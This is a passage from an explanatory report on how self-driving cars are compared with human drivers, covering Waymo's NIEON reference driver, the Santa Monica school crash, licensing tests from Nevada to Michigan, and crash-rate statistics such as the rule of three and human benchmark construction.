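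The drivers in the sample were also not especially careful. Two-thirds were under 35, and because the database identified events mainly by hard braking or swerving, it would have missed many drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. The researchers think the sample is closer to average drivers, or even worse ones, than to competent and careful ones. If so, a careful driver would have reacted earlier than these drivers did, which makes model 1's lateness more serious and some of model 2's early braking easier to defend.

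The method also tested only part of what makes a driver careful. Each simulation began with the speed the human had chosen and the distance the human had left, so neither model set its own approach speed.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's own reference driver is called NIEON, short for non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes it as representing an ideal human state for driving. Among the comparators, it is the ideally attentive driver rather than the competent and careful one. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such person exists, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

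NIEON's response time varies with the situation. Waymo's engineers fitted it to recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began, using a straight line:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of something surprising to the end of the surprising event, and the numbers a and b come from the data. Unlike model 1, NIEON therefore responds sooner to a danger that develops quickly. Changing a makes the reference driver slower or faster, much like choosing a different percentile of the population. Waymo uses a lower value of a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a human has to choose without knowing the outcome.

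Waymo used NIEON as a pass mark before it began driverless services in San Francisco and parts of Phoenix. Its engineers assembled more than 13,000 simulated scenarios and divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. Of these scenarios, 48 per cent involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and some had people stepping out from behind double-parked vehicles. Within each group, Waymo's system had to have no more collisions, and no more collisions with a high risk of serious injury, than NIEON. The system met these criteria, which allowed it to do worse than NIEON in an individual scenario.

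In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes. Across 16 of them, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, and NIEON, the reference driver, reduced it by 84 per cent. This is good evidence that the system responds well in emergencies, although Waymo's staff designed both NIEON and the comparison.

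All these tests begin after someone else has done something surprising. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between staying out of a conflict and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and they studied only the latter. Kusano and colleagues also test only urgent responses, and they list other methods that Waymo uses before it launches a service.

A test of emergency responses can penalise caution. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new Waymo software release braked earlier and harder than the previous release, which had braked lightly and passed close by, but the new release had more simulated collisions. Waymo made no further changes because the new release still met the criteria and behaved more conservatively.

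### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary facts in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

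According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's model calculated that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

If both drivers brake at 7.6 m/s² from 17 mph, the one who hits the girl at 14 mph started braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the one who hits her at 6 mph. Waymo's claim is plausible, since a computer can easily react that much sooner, but it also depends on an accurate estimate of how quickly an attentive person would have reacted.

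Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who wrote with Wagner about driving tests, thought Waymo was making the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver adjusts to visible risks before anyone runs into the road. Children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars are all reasons to slow down, and drivers should expect a child to step out from between vehicles during school drop-off. NIEON measures the reaction once the child is visible, but not whether the car should already have been more cautious. Koopman also told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

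A rough calculation shows how much a lower approach speed would have helped. Suppose the attentive human takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.6 m/s². That driver must have first seen the girl about 8.8 m away to hit her at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph. With the same reactions, a driver approaching at 15 mph would have hit her at about 8 mph, so slowing by 2 mph beforehand would have helped a human almost as much as having Waymo's reactions. A driver approaching at 12 mph would have stopped about 1.5 m short of her.

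Waymo's car was already 8 mph below the speed limit, and many human drivers would no doubt have been going faster. But its speed doesn't show whether the car had slowed for the children or was speeding up after a turn. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video so people could see what the girl was doing before she emerged, Axios reported.

The dispute also shows that the comparators can't be put in a single order of strictness. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, treats Koopman's careful driver as a stronger standard than Waymo's attentive one. Over many miles, a driver who never looks away might well have fewer crashes than a careful driver who sometimes does. In Santa Monica, though, NIEON hits the child, while a careful driver with slower reactions might have stopped in time.

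Koopman's standard is harder to turn into equations. Researchers can measure reaction times from recordings of emergencies, but the right speed for passing a row of parked cars depends on how likely a child is to step out and how much delay people will accept to avoid the risk. A driver who reacts in one second can go no faster than 9 mph and still stop for a child who appears 5 m ahead. Few people would call a driver careless for passing parked cars faster than that on an empty street at midnight.

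A regulator could record how fast attentive drivers pass a school at drop-off time and require an automated car to go no faster. It would have to do the same for bus stops, shopping streets and any other place where careful people slow down before they see a particular danger.

Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" so close to a school. The agency will examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, especially when children are arriving or leaving, and whether it keeps to posted speed limits (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

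## Driving tests for machines

An examiner riding in the car can judge things that a reference driver model leaves out, such as whether the car slows down near a school or waits its turn at a junction. Examiners have long judged learner drivers this way, and some authorities and researchers have adapted their methods for automated cars.

### Nevada's test of a Google car

On 1 May 2012, two officials of Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles sat in the back of a self-driving Toyota Prius while it drove 22 km around Las Vegas. Chris Urmson, who later wrote to NHTSA about Google's car without a steering wheel, sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong. For each common traffic situation, the officials marked whether the car had driven itself, needed some help from Urmson or handed him full control.

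*How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* draws on the examiners' log and related e-mails, which Harris obtained under freedom of information law. Google had mapped the area beforehand and chosen the route with the department's agreement. The company also set limits on the road and weather conditions.

The car drove well in ordinary traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and dropped back when a bicycle weaved in front of it. Bruce Breslow, the head of the department and one of the examiners, thought it was perhaps too cautious approaching some traffic lights. It stopped at a partly blocked road and Urmson had to take over. This was one of two times that Google's engineers took control.

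The route had no roundabouts, which Google had described as particularly challenging. Breslow told colleagues that they "can't fail an applicant" for being unable to use a roundabout if the company says that its car can't do so yet. That is reasonable if the licence also excludes roundabouts. But Google assured Nevada in writing that its cars could handle both roundabouts and rain, and the state had not observed them doing either.

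A British learner has much less influence over the test. Under *Car driving test*, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) instructions for examiners, the examiner manages the route, can change it on the way and keeps the whole test to between 38 and 40 minutes. A learner can't leave out roundabouts and would normally fail if the examiner had to take control.

The Prius passed, and Nevada issued the country's first licence for testing a self-driving car after a second drive in Carson City. The licence allowed Google to continue its experiments on public roads, but not to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

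### British and Dutch criteria

According to DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, British driving examiners observe the candidate's driving directly and assess it against a set of competencies, and the agency trains and supervises them to mark to a uniform standard. DVSA has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, to adapt this framework into behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. These are observable skills that an examiner can score, such as yielding to a pedestrian.

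According to *Automated vehicles*, officials will first use the competencies to assess applications for vehicle special orders, the legal exemptions a company needs to run a commercial pilot without a safety driver. The government expects the competencies to help later with full authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act, where its safety principles also apply.

Scoring behaviour can reveal bad driving that hurts nobody. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a car that navigates a busy multi-storey car park and then stops across two spaces. A measure such as time to collision would show no problem because the car has hit nothing, but no examiner would call the parking competent.

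The researchers propose a grid for turning such judgements into measurements. Each row is a competency, and each column is one of ten qualities of a good driver, such as patience, anticipation or communication. Engineers fill each cell with measurements and set the pass marks from data on good driving. One competency is responding to a member of the public who is directing traffic after a collision. Engineers might fill its awareness cell with the time the car takes to detect that person. The researchers admit that competencies can be subdivided almost indefinitely and that where to stop is somewhat arbitrary. They have not yet demonstrated the grid on actual scenarios.

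Observed driving plays a small part in British self-driving pilots. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Officials assess this by reviewing the applicant's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They may also ask for a driving demonstration before accepting an application for full review. This is a sensible use of a short drive, because a car that drives badly is clearly not ready.

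The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific comparator for assessing automated lane keeping systems. It would define the careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. Assessors would compare the system's behaviour with that of such a driver, using categories drawn from human driving standards. Dutch examiners have held a car licence for at least ten years, according to SWOV's *How has formal driver training been set up in the Netherlands?*, so the standard is well above that of a newly qualified driver.

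The Dutch have been working towards a licence for cars since at least 2018, when Cora van Nieuwenhuizen, then the infrastructure minister, promised a driving licence "for the car itself", according to a presentation by RDW. By 2020 RDW was developing a framework in which an "AI-driver" would compete in a virtual environment against an average human driver, the Dutch magazine Compact reported. Replacing the average driver with a would-be examiner raises the standard and makes the comparison easier to carry out. The average driver is a statistical construct, but RDW could ask people who qualify for the programme to drive the same motorway as the system and have the same assessors score both.

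### The Michigan licensing test

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan proposed licensing tests for self-driving vehicles in 2015. According to Degroat (2015), in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, one of their arguments was that the vehicles will vary in how well they drive, as people do, because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software.

Their colleagues have since built such a test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two parts. The Driver Licensing Test checks how a car reacts in situations engineers have chosen in advance, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates its crash rate in simulated traffic. An independent organisation would run both without needing access to the car's software.

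The researchers also justify testing everyday skills by citing a study in which more than 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a test devoted to rare events would miss the conditions in which most crashes happen.

The Driver Licensing Test has 14 scenarios, including cut-ins, turns at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrians crossing the road. Liu and colleagues state that these represent 71.5 per cent of all crashes in the urban conditions they studied, but elsewhere that they cover 71.5 per cent of crash types. The two claims differ because some types of crash are far more common than others.

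For each scenario, engineers work out how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash. In a simple cut-in where the gap is 20 m and closing at 10 m/s, a car that brakes at once needs at least 10² ÷ (2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s². If the gap is only 10 m, it needs 5 m/s². The engineers then compare the required braking with that of human drivers, using 11,701 real cut-ins from a public set of driving recordings, and assign a risk level:

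| Risk level | Human drivers who braked at least that hard |
|---|---|
| Trivial | More than 80% |
| Low | 10% to 80% |
| Mid | 1% to 10% |
| High | Less than 1% |
| Infeasible | None |

The test cases come from the low, mid and high risk levels, with more from the high end. Leaving out the infeasible cases serves the same purpose as a reference driver model, because the car isn't penalized for crashes that no human is likely to prevent. But the recordings only show how hard people braked, and they may have been able to brake harder. Most drivers in the sample never needed an emergency stop, so a high-risk case is one that requires unusually hard braking, not necessarily one that most people would fail.

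The car attempts each case three times, because modern driving software may behave differently each time it meets the same situation. A collision in any run fails the case, and failing any case fails the whole test.

This rule is demanding because the 14 scenarios contain 723 cases, each run three times, for a total of 2,169 runs. A car with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on each run, independently of the others, would pass the whole test only about 11 per cent of the time. A fault confined to one case is easier to miss. A car that crashes in a tenth of its attempts at a particular junction has a 73 per cent chance of completing all three runs there without crashing.

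### How Autoware performed

Liu and colleagues tried the method on Autoware, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. They tested it in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track, in conditions that represented dry city streets in daylight with a 30 mph limit. In the table, "the car" is the one Autoware drove.

| Scenario | Cases | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 | 40 |
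| Another car cuts in | 46 | 32 |
| A car going the same way drifts out of its lane | 46 | 39 |
| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 0 |
| An oncoming car turns left across the car's path | 57 | 36 |
| The car turns left | 53 | 53 |
| Another car turns right as the car goes straight on | 72 | 33 |
| The car turns right | 37 | 26 |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 33 | 7 |
| A pedestrian uses a crossing | 50 | 50 |
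| The car enters a roundabout | 40 | 40 |
| Another car enters a roundabout | 74 | 19 |
| A stopped vehicle blocks part of the road | 84 | 84 |
| Traffic lights | 40 | 40 |

Autoware passed every case in six scenarios and failed at least one in the other eight, so it failed the test. (The preprint's introduction mentions eight passes, which seems to be a mistake.) Except in right turns, the software did well when it had to give way and badly when somebody else should have given way and didn't. Pedestrians stepping off the kerb at a marked crossing were safe in all 50 cases, but away from a crossing the car hit them in 26 of 33. In one of these cases the pedestrian started 14.7 m away, which the researchers classed as low risk, but the software braked late and gently. An examiner on a quiet route where everyone obeyed the rules would have seen mostly the situations that the software handled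 well.

A system can avoid collisions and still drive worse than a person. Autoware took an average of 1.31 seconds to react to pedestrians at crossings and 1.02 seconds when entering roundabouts, slower than three-quarters of human drivers, yet it passed both scenarios. Passing requires zero crashes, regardless of how a human would do. A careful driver might well crash at least once in 2,169 emergencies, so a system that fails the test isn't necessarily worse than a person, but its failures show which situations need attention.

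The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the real track to show that the method works on a commercial car. The Tesla used Full Self-Driving, a system that requires a driver ready to intervene. One robotic platform carried a dummy car into the Tesla's path, and another carried a dummy child. The Tesla stopped in time in all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios.

For these trials, the researchers measured the speed the Tesla chose, 20 mph, and calculated the test cases from it. A car that chose 15 mph would presumably have faced a child who stepped out closer to it, and so would have gained nothing from its caution. Waymo's attentive driver also takes the approach speed as given.

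In an opinion article in The Hill, Mcity describes a larger version with roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios. Mcity has given several commercial systems the licensing test and found deficiencies that required software changes.

### Sampling rare events more often

The Driving Intelligence Test counts crashes over whole trips, so a cautious car gets credit for the crashes it avoids by staying out of dangerous situations. The test is hard to carry out because crashes are rare. Michigan's drivers have about 3 per million miles, so a simulated car that was just as safe would cover about 333,000 miles between crashes on average.

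To save time, the engineers make other road users behave dangerously more often than they do in reality, and then correct for this in the arithmetic. Statisticians call the technique importance sampling. An invented example shows how it works:

1. In ordinary traffic, another driver pulls out dangerously on 1 lap in 10,000. The automated car crashes in a fifth of these cases and never otherwise, so its true rate is 1 crash in 50,000 laps.
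2. The engineers make the other driver pull out on 1 lap in 10, which is 1,000 times too often.
3. In 1,000 laps, the other driver pulls out about 100 times and the automated car crashes about 20 times.
4. Each crash counts as only a thousandth of a crash. The total is 20 × 0.001, or 0.02 crashes in 1,000 laps, which is again 1 in 50,000.

An ordinary simulation would have needed a million laps to produce those 20 crashes. The general rule is to weight each crash by the probability of its circumstances in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in the test. A crash on a lap where nobody pulled out would count as 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11 crashes, because such laps are slightly rarer in the test than in ordinary traffic.

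The correction depends on knowing how often the dangerous event really happens. If drivers in fact pull out on 1 lap in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. An event that the simulation never produces, such as a ladder falling off a van, adds nothing to the estimate however many laps the car drives.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, with a similar mix of crash types and locations. This match is good evidence about the situations in which people crash, but weaker evidence about situations that confuse software but not people, because those don't appear in human crash records.

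In about 3,500 laps of the simulated track, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate includes impacts below 5 mph, many of which are probably missing from official records of human driving, but this could hardly explain a thousandfold difference. The researchers note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

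The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The fault appeared only when the two cars were in certain positions, so a list of standard scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it. On another lap, the car stopped during a left turn on a green light because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a driver facing a red light would drive through the junction.

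### Deserved trust and familiar rituals

Liu wants the United States to adopt a national driving test for automated vehicles. He said it would help companies face "less resistance from the cities" where they want to operate, and that any company confident enough to deploy on a large scale should find a basic competency test easy (Fortune, 2024). He acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

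In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar licensing routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. This is plausible because most adults know what it means to fail a driving test for not stopping at a crossing, while few could follow a safety case hundreds of pages long.

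But people may trust an exam because it is familiar, even if it doesn't separate safe cars from dangerous ones. That trust is deserved only if a dangerous car would probably fail. At Autoware's estimated crash rate, a car would complete a 22 km drive like the one in Las Vegas without a crash about 96 per cent of the time. Suppose that half the cars tested for a licence have this crash rate and the other half almost never crash. A drive without a crash raises the chance that a car is one of the safe ones only from 50 to 51 per cent.

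An examiner who scores behaviour can do better, because dangerous cars may hesitate, drift or brake late long before they hit anything. If the examiner fails nine in ten of the dangerous cars and none of the safe ones, a pass raises the chance that a car is safe to 91 per cent. Passengers couldn't tell from the certificate which kind of exam the car had passed, so a regulator should find out how often systems known to be bad pass the exam before asking the public to rely on it.

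A scheme in Munich shows how easily a licence can become publicity. The Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025) invited companies and researchers to have their systems tested before a motor show that September. The university's Institute of Automotive Technology ran the scheme with the inspection company DEKRA, the show's organisers and the German car industry's association. Markus Lienkamp, one of Pfotenhauer's co-authors, works at the institute. Systems that still needed a human driver's supervision could enter, and all the cars had a safety driver for the demonstration rides. Successful entrants received a symbolic licence at a press ceremony, which the university's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* promoted as "a strong message for your communication work".

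DEKRA's tests may have been rigorous, and the organisers were open about the licence being symbolic. To make it easier to take part, the organisers gave entrants a detailed map and sensor recordings of the route in advance. That suits a demonstration, but in a licensing exam it would let a developer prepare the car for those particular streets. The Michigan researchers guard against this by randomising the other vehicles' starting positions and behaviour on every lap.

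Dirk Stenkamp, president of the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection companies, made a more limited claim after the university's research car completed a test drive in Berlin. He said the drive showed that autonomous driving is "technically possible even in complex urban traffic", All About Industries reported. One drive is enough to show that, but not to estimate how often the car would crash if it drove the same streets every day.

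## Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers

The most direct way to measure an automated car's crash rate is to let it drive, count the crashes and divide by the miles driven. If the rate is no higher than that of human drivers on the same streets, the car does no more harm than they do, even if it drives differently from them. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long distance before its crash rate is reliable.

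### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile and that every mile carries the same small risk. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). If the fleet has in fact driven n miles without a death, r can't be very high, because a high rate would make such a record unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5 per cent:

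e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If there are no crashes in n miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one crash and 6.3/n after two.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American traffic death rate in 2022 as about 1.34 per 100 million miles. In 2024 more than 39,000 people died, according to a newspaper article that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate had fallen to roughly 1.2. To rule out a higher rate, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles, without a death.

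The argument goes back to Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Driving to safety* (2016), whose abstract Schneier reproduces, they calculated that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have taken decades or centuries to drive that far.

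Cars that are only a little safer than human drivers need the larger distances to prove it. A fleet whose true death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate needs about 4.5 billion miles for an even chance of proving that its rate is lower. Over that distance we would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the fleet, and 43 is only just low enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, or 250 million in little over a year. But Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could demonstrate before releasing its cars, and Waymo drove most of its miles while already running a taxi service.

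Comparing rates of more common outcomes takes far fewer miles of driving. In the table, the human rate for fatal crashes comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The other rates come from Waymo's Safety Impact page.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to rule out a higher rate |
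|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

These rates count vehicles, so a two-car collision that kills one person adds two to the number of vehicles in fatal crashes but only one to the national death toll. This is partly why the top row is higher than 1.2 per 100 million. According to Waymo's page, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash has to compare its rate with the higher figure.

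### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo's researchers have compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in two peer-reviewed papers. The first, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. They later extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The company has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

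| Outcome | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag deploys | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rates, the largest source of uncertainty, as exact.

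Teoh and colleagues did their own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes of the kind that people report to the police, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. Its overall rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

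Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because they depend less on what police or companies record. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers, first over 3.8 million miles and then over 25.3 million. In the longer study, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

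### How researchers build the human benchmark

Nobody keeps a record of every crash and every mile driven by people, so researchers have to assemble one. Waymo's method goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect police crash reports and official traffic estimates for the counties where the cars operate.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways.
3. Count the vehicles in each type of crash and divide by the miles.
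4. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes.
5. For injury crashes, allow for the 32 per cent that people never report to the police.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes by dividing the reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If people fail to report some of those too, its figures understate its advantage.

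These choices greatly affect the human benchmark for San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, without correcting for unreported crashes and for a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, counting every alleged injury, is 0.67 per million miles. That is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only 47 per cent below Teoh and colleagues' figure. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo because it includes all of Waymo's known injury crashes but only the human drivers' crashes that people reported. Waymo's rate is lower than either benchmark, but a regulator should be wary of quoting the size of the difference.

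### Minor crashes

Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the two sets of reports aren't directly comparable. Waymo avoids most of this problem by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. Teoh and colleagues instead read each company report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash.

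Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, they rejected 308 and kept 64, including the doubtful ones. The result depends heavily on that judgement. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's true rate would reach the human rate only if they had rejected 139 incidents by mistake. An error that large is unlikely, because only 16 per cent of all the reports they rejected, from every company, mentioned police involvement.

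### Roads, hours and vehicles

Both comparisons leave out freeways, but the driving they compare still differs. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets are probably milder. But 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. Neither study could adjust for the time of day, because the official traffic estimates don't record it.

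Because Waymo's cars are also newer than most, Swiss Re made a second comparison with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions fell only slightly, to 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury, so modern brakes and driver aids explain little of the difference.

Some driverless cars are empty when they crash, so they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 had no occupants. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at driverless crashes from all companies and estimated that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

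That doesn't remove 42 per cent of the safety benefit, because Jang compared only what happened once a crash had occurred. The IIHS figures allow a rough correction. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, about 29 of the 64 crashes would have involved an injury, rather than 21 (counting unknown injuries as injuries), and Waymo's advantage would fall from 75 to 66 per cent. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

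### Crashes that other people cause

Waymo and IIHS count crashes regardless of fault, so they don't have to assign blame, but even a perfect driver would still have crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the confidence interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so this difference could be due to chance.

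A driver hit from behind can still be partly to blame, for example for braking without reason. Understanding AI found that Waymo's own mistakes were mostly cautious ones like this, such as stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a driverless Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped just beyond an entrance ramp. An SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

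The company's comparison would leave out this crash simply because nothing touched the Waymo. The rule is consistent, since police records don't count a human driver's car either if nothing hits it. But if automated cars obstruct traffic more often than people do, the comparison will miss some of the harm.

### Who supplies the data

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and it does so voluntarily. It also writes the crash reports that outsiders read. Jang tested how far the narratives in such reports, from Waymo and other companies, could mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. An AI model that read the companies' narratives identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. The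 narratives also often omitted airbag deployments that were recorded in a separate field.

This is a good reason to prefer outcomes such as injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must report in a fixed field. A company could still withhold information. NHTSA took action against Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, for not fully reporting a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. But hiding hundreds of injury crashes from police, insurers and the people involved would be very difficult, and Waymo's lead over human drivers is too large for a few missing reports to explain.

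### Fatal crashes

No Waymo was in a fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 2.2. A fleet with the human rate would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

Waymo's cars have since been involved in several deaths. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, reports that in January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 mph hit a line of vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after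 being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

If the deaths in San Francisco and of the motorcyclist were the only ones by June 2026, Waymo had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Average drivers would have had about six over the same distance. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6.3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. The record is encouraging but falls slightly short of the usual standard of proof, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

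### From the average driver to the careful one

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers because the company wanted to measure its cars' effect on the roads as they are. That is a sensible aim, but a regulator who has promised equality with a careful and competent driver has to determine whether the cars match that driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans "does not mean an L4 deployment is 'safe'" (L4 is the industry's term for cars like Waymo's). Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site critical of car traffic, called the human standard "way too low" in its headline about the study.

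In the invented population used earlier to compare standards, a car that crashed 10 per cent less often than the average driver would still crash 80 per cent more often than a careful driver. Beating the average is therefore evidence that a car matches a careful driver only if the margin is large.

To do better than the Waymo cars in the IIHS study, careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver, even though they too get hit at red lights. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured it. Waymo says on its page that it doesn't use a stricter benchmark because mileage figures for unimpaired drivers aren't available. The British government cited similar uncertainty when it refused to set a numerical target.

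An overall crash rate can also hide worse results for one group of road users. Teoh and colleagues recorded three crashes between Waymos and cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's much longer record, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65 for average drivers. The early figure was probably bad luck, but there was too little data in 2024 to know that.

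### New cities and new roads

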